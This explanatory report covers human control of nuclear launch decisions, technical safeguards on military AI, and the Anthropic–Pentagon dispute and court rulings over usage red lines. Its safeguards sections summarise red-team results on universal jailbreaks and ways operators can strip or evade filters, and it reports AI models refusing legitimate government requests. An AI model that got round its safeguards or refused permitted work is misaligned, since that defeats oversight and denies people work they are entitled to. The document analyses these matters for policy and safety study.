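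A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would restrict first use of nuclear weapons. Its text, which Sirota quotes in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, bars spending federal money on a first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Supporters think this would give officers a clear legal reason to refuse a launch order. Opponents can object that the bill defines a first strike as one made before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. Read literally, this would stop a president from launching while enemy missiles were still in the air. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one trusts the warning systems, which have produced false alarms.

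The two sponsors have introduced versions of the bill since 2017, most recently in January 2025 with 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate. By February 2026 no committee had held a hearing on it, according to a Common Dreams opinion piece, *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. In August a Resistbot petition supporting the bill, *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, said it still had no Republican co-sponsors. The bill expires with the present Congress. The Democratic majorities in the next Congress could take it up, but Trump would almost certainly veto it.

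### Promises that a human will decide

Since 2022, US administrations have also promised that AI will not make the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but the wording of that promise has varied in important ways.

| Statement | What humans will control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | What a person must do to count as "in the loop" |
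| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | The role of AI in warnings and advice |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions | A remedy, since it only states a policy |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as an American official described it | "Major" military operations of any kind | What counts as major, and what involvement means |

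The 2022 promise is the broadest on nuclear weapons because it covers the information that reaches the president. The United States put similar language into a declaration on military AI that it offered to other governments in February 2023, but dropped the nuclear passage from the version that dozens of countries endorsed that November. When Biden met Xi in Peru a year later, they affirmed the narrower principle that humans, not AI, must make decisions about nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the American statement, which is significant because China had long resisted nuclear arms talks.

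Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but being "involved" is less than having control. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work or who will monitor it.

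No treaty backs any of these promises. Several experts want the governments to start by agreeing on definitions. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and China cannot use the phrase for different levels of automation. Neither government has endorsed the proposal. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball asks the nuclear powers for a formal, preferably binding commitment. He also wants them to discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems that would block AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

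Other diplomatic routes look no easier. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. However, the Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions.

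One reason for hope is that the 2024 promise is easy to keep where hardware already enforces it. An American launch still needs officers to check codes and turn keys, so the United States would have to rebuild its launch centres to let software fire a missile. No comparable barrier keeps AI out of the advice a president receives. Kimball warns that AI could give commanders under pressure a ready-made menu of responses, which they may trust too much. A president could follow an AI system's assessment after having only five minutes to read it, without breaking the promise.

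## Which limits on AI use can be enforced by technical means?

The lock on a nuclear warhead only has to detect whether someone has entered the right code. A company that wants to stop customers from using its AI for mass surveillance has to define mass surveillance in terms a computer can detect, and it needs some control over the computer that does the detecting.

An AI model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn a request into an answer. Whoever runs that software decides which safeguards run alongside it. When people use ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the model and can check every request. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without such checks. On a classified network, which the government keeps separate from the public internet, the supplier's control over these safeguards depends on whether the supplier,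 a contractor or the military runs the model.

### Eight kinds of safeguard

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. This changes the model's weights so that it is likely to refuse, and any copy of those weights has the same tendency. But the tendency is not a fixed rule, so a model may refuse a request once and answer a similar one later.

Filters can use separate AI programs called classifiers, which score each request before the model receives it, or each answer before the user sees it, and block anything that scores too high. A company can retrain a classifier much faster than it can train a new model, but whoever controls the server can run the model without the classifier.

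Monitoring software records requests and answers so that someone can look for misuse later, but it doesn't block misuse by itself. The supplier can use it to detect misuse only if the supplier can read the records, which a customer that handles secret information may not allow.

Account controls determine who can use a system, so they suit limits that concern people and organisations. OpenAI, for example, could enforce its exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies by not giving them accounts. It would be harder to stop someone with an account elsewhere in the Pentagon from running a search on an agency's behalf.

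In a cloud-only deployment, the supplier keeps the weights on servers that run its own software, and customers send requests over a network. Customers never hold the weights, so they have no copy to run without the other safeguards. But isolation depends on people setting it up correctly, and in several tests in 2026, misconfigured isolation let AI agents reach real systems.

Company staff who work alongside the customer can notice uses that software would miss, for example when analysts' requests change in an odd way, but the customer can withdraw the staff's access.

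A supplier that runs the servers can also withdraw the service, as Microsoft did to part of the Israeli defence ministry, but one that has delivered a working copy can only refuse to provide the next version.

Chips could enforce some limits. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their owner regularly renews a digital licence. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can also run a model in a protected area and, with a suitable processor, prove to a distant computer which software is running there. A supplier could use this to release its model's weights only to machines that also run its filter, so the filter would stay in place even on the customer's own network. The customer would have to agree to this. The chip could confirm that the filter was running, but not why someone had sent a request.

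| Safeguard | Who can remove it? | Does it survive on a classified network? | Does it survive with downloadable weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights and can retrain the model | Yes, but the developer may be unable to correct them after delivery | Only until someone retrains the model |
| Filters | Whoever runs the servers | Yes, if the operator keeps them running | No, the user can leave them out |
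| Monitoring and logs | Whoever runs the servers | Yes, but the supplier may not see them | No |
| Account controls | Whoever issues the accounts | Yes, though the customer may issue them | No |
| Cloud-only deployment | The supplier, by handing over the weights | Yes, if the supplier's software runs inside the network | No, the user already has a copy |
| Staff on site | The customer | Yes, with security clearances | No |
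| Withdrawal of service | The supplier, or a government that orders it to continue | Only if the supplier controls the servers | No, copies keep working |
| Chip limits | The holder of the licence keys, or perhaps an owner who tampers with the chip | Only if the government accepts such chips | A licence does, but it limits computing power and not the purpose |

### Claude Gov

In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic built for national-security customers. The fullest public account of its safeguards is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026). Much of the technical detail comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector work. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with military operations, but the government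 offered no evidence to contradict him.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker versions of these layers. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its usage policy allows work that the commercial one restricts, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy still contains the two red lines, but Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

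Anthropic has the most influence over its models during training, and it has used that influence partly to make Claude Gov refuse less. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, while Claude Gov handles it better. The company told the appeals court that it could influence how its models operate for the Pentagon only before they are deployed.

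After Anthropic delivers Claude to the military, it cannot see how the military uses the model, turn it off, or patch it the way software companies patch programs. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

These facts weakened the government's case that Anthropic might interfere with a military operation. On 17 March Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he discussed only the danger of model updates, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it.

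Testing reduces the risk of unwanted model behaviour but cannot remove it, because testers compare a model's answers to sample prompts with those of earlier models and people, and could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the same concern applies to every supplier whose model the Pentagon cannot inspect.

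In September Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. His opinion noted that restrictions in Claude had already stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested.

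The two courts' findings are more compatible than they seem. Anthropic could train a model to refuse requests that resemble surveillance before delivering it. But if the model answered a request, Anthropic could not find out whether a surveillance programme used the answer. Trained refusals could therefore obstruct legitimate users without reliably enforcing the red lines.

The refusals that government lawyers cited most often occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from CDC staff. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

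Michael also complained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. By the judge's account of the technology, such a call could have changed only what the contract permitted. The military could have gone ahead without calling if Claude accepted the request, and Anthropic could not have altered the deployed model during the call if Claude refused.

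### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI wanted to keep the control over its model that Anthropic lacked. It says it runs the model in the cloud with a safety stack of filters, monitoring and access controls, can update the classifiers, and does not supply versions without safety training. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The third of these prohibits high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

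If the system works as OpenAI describes, the company can respond to misuse as it happens. Tillipman writes that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available because it could block a forbidden use in the moment.

Control over the filters would also let OpenAI interrupt a military operation, which officials said they feared from Anthropic. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that a supplier would disable the system during an operation. The terms may remove that risk legally, but a supplier that runs the filters can stop a request more easily than one that cannot reach its model.

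When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, part of the safety stack did not yet exist. In early March, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's red lines relied partly on technical systems it planned to build. Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's national-security policy, said on 4 March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The technical details were supposed to be settled during a three-month implementation period. OpenAI had already said on 28 February that it was confident nobody could use its models for mass surveillance under the agreement.

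Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, was more cautious. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post on the blog Windows on Theory, he wrote that it was too soon to "declare victory" and that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built. He expected building them to be difficult because the company knew less about military applications and its staff would need clearances, so he thought it essential to start with the least risky and most familiar uses.

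OpenAI's technical argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not cover. Barak adds that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, so a model in a distant data centre would be a poor choice. But a cloud model could direct a weapon wherever the link is reliable, and crews already control large armed drones by satellite. Barak also accepts that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets.

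The cloud-only rule covers only the models that OpenAI supplies under this agreement. OpenAI's safety stack does not apply to the downloadable models that the Pentagon reportedly used in its drone-swarm trial.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's approach in a memo to his staff, which The Information published. He wrote that in military use such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He also wrote that Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier to block certain uses, which he thought was meant to placate unhappy employees, but a person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Information that the company was not working with Palantir on defence. Amodei's percentages are an impression, and he was criticising a rival that had just won the Pentagon's favour.

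Critics also doubt that OpenAI could keep the safeguards in place. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* accepts that engineers on site may give OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic would have had, but questions whether the company would refuse if the Pentagon, after punishing Anthropic, told it to remove a filter. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the government wanted. Outsiders cannot check what OpenAI is entitled to refuse because neither side has released the contract (The Intercept, 2026).

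### One request for two purposes

Suppose a user gives a model a person's phone records and asks it to summarise their contacts and regular movements. The user might be an investigator with a warrant for one suspect in a bombing, or an agency working through everyone who attended a protest. The model and any filter used with it receive the same words in both cases.

As Amodei argued in his memo, software cannot tell the cases apart without information on whose data it has, how the user obtained the data, what legal authority covers the search and how many similar searches are taking place. A model cannot independently check whether the data comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether a person will review its output before a weapon fires. It usually has only the user's account, which may be false.

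Barak, who works at OpenAI, describes the same problem. He imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the US tax authority, whose leaders then order audits of their political enemies. Each agent might conduct a proper audit without knowing why someone chose that taxpayer. Human officials read the news and talk to each other, so they might notice the pattern.

| Limit | What would reveal a breach? | Can a filter detect it? |
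|---|---|---|
| No instructions for making a biological weapon | The content of the answer | Often, because the content itself is forbidden |
| No model running on a weapon | Where the model runs | No, but a cloud-only deployment can prevent it |
| No weapon that selects its own targets | Whether a person chose the target | Not from the request alone |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Whose data it is, how many people are involved and under what authority | Only partly, from patterns across many requests |
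| No politically motivated prosecution | Why officials chose this person | Almost never |

Software can detect the scale of AI use more easily than its purpose, because it can count requests. Barak argues that a safety stack does not have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, since such surveillance needs so many requests. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of recognising each request in a surveillance programme, the chance that it recognises none of 1,000 requests is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

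This argument depends on someone investigating the first few alerts. A filter that only blocked the requests it recognised would let about 990 of the 1,000 through. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a surveillance programme would probably send nearly identical requests, and a filter that missed one would probably miss most of the others.

A supplier could instead limit how many people's records anyone can analyse, which would partly restore an old protection. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* observes that scale and cost used to be the strongest obstacle to searching the data the government buys, because nobody could read every text message sent in a month. But the limit would have to apply to the whole agency. If each analyst could analyse 200 people's records a day, 1,000 analysts working 250 days a year could cover 50 million people, roughly one American in seven.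 An agency could also get around the limit by dividing the work among several suppliers, each of which would see only its own share.

A limit on how many Americans' records an AI system processes can stop legitimate work. The Pentagon has nearly three million military and civilian staff, so it may need to process records in bulk to handle their pay, health care or security clearances.

Before engineers can build a filter for surveillance, someone has to decide which examples count as surveillance. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the US government defended its bulk collection of phone records by arguing that the records had less privacy protection than the conversations. A classifier trained on this view would have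 allowed analysis of those records while working as intended.

Software could more reliably limit the purposes AI is used for if an outside authority had to approve each use. For example, a court could attach a digital signature to each warrant, and a database could release a person's records only after checking the signature. A false claim in the prompt would then not release the records. But investigators often do not need a warrant for data the government has bought, so courts would not issue signatures for the records that worried Anthropic most unless Congress first required approval.

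### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

The best measurements concern dangerous content such as instructions for biological weapons, which a filter can often recognise from the text alone. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. But the time needed to find one had increased, from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

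Andy Zou and colleagues (2025) reported similarly mixed results from a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and no agent resisted them all. A 3% success rate may be tolerable if each breach does little harm, but it is much less so if an attacker needs only one success or can keep trying.

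Filtering with classifiers can improve considerably on trained refusals. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested Claude on 10,000 artificial prompts seeking information about chemical and biological weapons. Adding classifiers reduced the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing required by about 24%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight stages within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

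Anthropic described an improved system in January 2026. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, and the system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. These are the company's own tests, so they deserve less weight than independent ones, although Anthropic gave outside participants an incentive to succeed by paying for successful attacks.

The rate of mistaken refusals matters because forbidden requests are probably rare. Suppose that a military network handles a million requests a day, that 100 of them belong to a forbidden surveillance programme, and that a filter flags 90 of those. If the filter flags 0.38% of the other requests, reviewers receive about 3,890 alerts a day, of which 2% are genuine. If it flags 0.05%, they receive about 590, of which 15% are genuine. At five minutes per alert, the first case requires about 40 full-time reviewers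 and the second about six, all with security clearances. A surveillance filter would probably make more mistakes than a filter for weapons instructions, because the text reveals less about whether a request is forbidden.

Transformer cites the UK institute's findings to argue that the Pentagon could easily get past OpenAI's filters. The Pentagon has the skill and the time, but its users would have to attack the filters deliberately and repeatedly, and OpenAI might notice. It would be simpler for the Pentagon to order OpenAI to remove the filters. The published tests do not measure how a supplier responds to such an order.

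Outsiders have quickly and cheaply removed trained refusals from models with downloadable weights, so some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), including researchers at the UK institute, removed material relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of further training. However, it could still use such information if a user supplied it. This weakness would matter even more for surveillance, because the user already has the phone records and needs the model only to analyse them.

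## Who should be able to enforce limits on military AI?

Software safeguards restrain an army only while someone has the right and the means to keep them in place. Anthropic claimed the right to keep two limits on Claude, the Pentagon denied that it had this right, and the dispute moved from contract talks to social media and then to two federal courts. The judges decided how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, but not whether the limits were wise or who should set them.

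### From a negotiation to a blacklist

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to its AI platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which treated these facts as undisputed. From 4 December, Amodei and Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, exchanged draft wording by email. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

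The dispute became public in January, when Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include lawful-use language and Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the two men met on 24 February, by Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

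Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation, which *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls unprecedented. He also forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write invoices. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban.

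The formal reasons came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have made the risk assessment, but Michael made it while he was also negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, as the company received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

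Hegseth had relied on two statutes that had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Hegseth's and Trump's orders on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Anthropic had described a larger harm, telling Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts.

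### What the Pentagon needs from a supplier

A commander who gives software a lawful task needs to know that the software will do it. Suppose dozens of drones attack a ship, and an officer asks a model to match them with interceptors faster than the crew could. Whether this counts as autonomous warfare depends on how the supplier defines the term, and the officer has no time to ask. A refusal would endanger the crew as much as sabotage would, whatever the supplier's motive.

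The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes this argument about motive. The institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, also argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If suppliers had a right to restrict the armed forces, companies with less popular views than Anthropic's would have it too. A firm with large sales in China could forbid the use of its software to defend Taiwan. If the Pentagon bought from ten suppliers that each ruled out two lawful uses, its officers might have to track 20 exclusions.

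Michael was still making the practical version of this case in his CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He defended his claim that Anthropic forbade weapons development by asking, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" However, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which is sympathetic to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. If that is right, Michael was describing a much stricter policy than the one the courts reviewed. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This suggests officers found the models useful, and perhaps that they had no replacement ready.

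The democratic argument is incomplete because "elected officials" in this dispute meant the president and his appointees. Congress has neither authorised nor banned fully autonomous weapons, and it has not said what agencies may do with AI and purchased data. "All lawful uses" therefore includes uses Congress has not yet considered, with the government's own lawyers interpreting what is lawful. The Pentagon has a good claim to be free of one company's preferences, but a weaker claim to speak for the public on these two questions.

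The argument also doesn't justify everything the government did. A buyer that needs a tool without limits can buy a different one. Lawfare published an analysis arguing that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", and Anthropic was offering to help with the transition.

### What Anthropic claims to know

Anthropic defends its two red lines on different grounds, and its argument on weapons is about engineering. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess the Pentagon about operations. He did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Lin's account gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far short Claude falls. Small error rates matter at military scale, because a model that identified targets correctly 99%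 of the time would make 20 mistakes a day if it judged 2,000 objects.

A manufacturer often knows its product's limits best. Aircraft makers set a maximum speed for each type, and air forces generally respect it. But a pilot may exceed that speed to escape a missile, and the maker has no say. The Pentagon runs its own tests of Claude and could likewise accept a risk that Anthropic would not. Anthropic's expertise therefore gives it a strong case for warning the Pentagon, and for refusing responsibility if the Pentagon ignores the warning. Its case for forbidding a use rests more on the people a faulty weapon might kill, who have not agreed to the risk.

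In emails that Lin quotes, Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do with data about Americans. He also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. An analyst might ask about one suspect, and the system might compile files on everyone the suspect had met. Better engineering could fix this problem but not the gap in the law, and an AI company has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have.

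Anthropic does not need that expertise to decline to take part, just as a printer may refuse to print a lawful pamphlet without claiming to make law. During the talks, Michael responded by asking Anthropic to trust the department's "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei could not check whether that trust was justified, because Anthropic could not see what users asked Claude to do.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

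Hegseth's first designation relied on Section 3252, a 2011 law that Congress passed after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to put malware on the Pentagon's classified networks. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that this wording meant covert acts and hacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond, and had not considered milder measures, which the law requires.

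The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a similar definition but covers "any person". Its list of dangerous acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it deliberately trains the model to refuse some tasks, which made manipulation a "certainty" rather than merely a risk. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the statute made them irrelevant.

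The disagreement over the 2018 law is about how much the surrounding words narrow "manipulate". Suppose a museum forbids anyone to scratch, stain or otherwise mark a painting. A curator who writes an inventory number on the back has marked it in the dictionary sense, but most readers would say the rule concerns damage. Anthropic reads the statute the same way, because "manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a narrower set of threats. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although it already had a law about adversaries, but that difference concerns who creates the risk more than what they must do to create it.

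Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to consider the free-speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did fit the statute's definition, but this is almost certainly an error for "did not".

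| | Judge Lin, 27 August | Judges Katsas and Rao, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | None after delivery; its limits were "purely contractual" | It could train refusals into the model beforehand |
| Why the government acted | To make an example of a critic | Anthropic refused a contract term |
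| Result | Designation unlawful, but the Pentagon may choose another supplier | Designation stands, so contractors may not use Claude in work for the Pentagon |

### Punishment for speech or a failed negotiation?

The courts looked at the same few months but also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas noted that Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Hegseth acted only when the talks broke down. Katsas wrote, "The nub of this dispute was contractual." Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without a security complaint. During that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.

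Each judge showed that one possible cause had been present for years without provoking the government. But in February 2026 Anthropic's refusal and the publicity occurred together, so we cannot tell from the timeline which of them mattered. Other evidence is mixed. Hegseth first threatened the designation in a private meeting and made it conditional on the contract clause, which supports Katsas's view. But government lawyers later told Lin's court that they feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing.

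Lin also had a broader set of measures to judge. A failed negotiation can explain why the Pentagon would exclude one product, but not why the government ordered the housing regulator to stop using it or banned contractors from doing private business with Anthropic. The government's later conduct also counted against it. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was reluctant to say no.

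On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Its petition argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of bad motive (*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, on the blog Bot Mutiny, 2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

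The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few petitions for full-court review. Still, this petition is stronger than most because the panel was split and a ruling in California conflicts with its decision.

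### What the rulings mean for limits built into a model

Lin stressed that Anthropic could not technically enforce its policy once the military had the model, while the Washington majority stressed that it could do so beforehand through training. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

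Under these rulings, the more effective a limit is, the riskier it is for the supplier. The table shows how each court's reasoning would probably apply to four ways of imposing the same limit. The courts considered only contract terms and trained refusals, so the other rows are inferences.

| Limit | Can it stop a forbidden use? | Lin's reading of the 2011 law | The majority's reading of the 2018 law |
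|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause only | No | Not a supply chain risk | Probably not manipulation, since the software does whatever the user asks |
| Refusals that the supplier discloses | Sometimes | Not a risk, because the supplier acts openly | Manipulation |
| Filter that the supplier runs | Often, while the user waits | Probably not a risk, if the supplier discloses it | Manipulation, and the supplier could change the filter during an operation |
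| Refusals that the supplier hides | Sometimes | Possibly sabotage | Manipulation |

Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with nerve agents. By the majority's reasoning, all of them manipulate their products, so the statute's definition does little to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones. The defence secretary mainly makes that choice. Hegseth has not designated OpenAI, for example, although the company says it runs its own filters on the Pentagon's requests. CCIA, an association of technology companies that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also creates uncertainty for contractors.

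The ruling does not make refusals illegal or restrict a company's sales to other customers. Its defenders can say that officials must be able to act on a risk before it causes harm, and that the Pentagon knows better than judges which suppliers it can depend on. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had already questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

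Suppliers will most likely respond by removing refusals from their military versions and relying on contract clauses. This would make the models more predictable for commanders, but it would also remove some protection that the Pentagon presumably wants, because a model that refuses to help make a nerve agent restrains a rogue officer as well as a thief. A supplier could reduce its risk of designation by giving the Pentagon a full list of the remaining refusals and letting Pentagon testers try them. Officials could then plan around the limits and would have less reason to fear hidden changes. But the majority's reasoning about "manipulate" does not depend on secrecy, so even a supplier that disclosed everything could still be designated.

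### When the supplier does hold the switch

The military's fear of a supplier's veto is reasonable, and Starlink is an example of the risk. Ukraine's army has relied on this satellite internet service, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since 2022 to coordinate artillery and fly drones. SpaceX decides where the service works and which terminals may connect, so it has the continuing control that Anthropic lacked.

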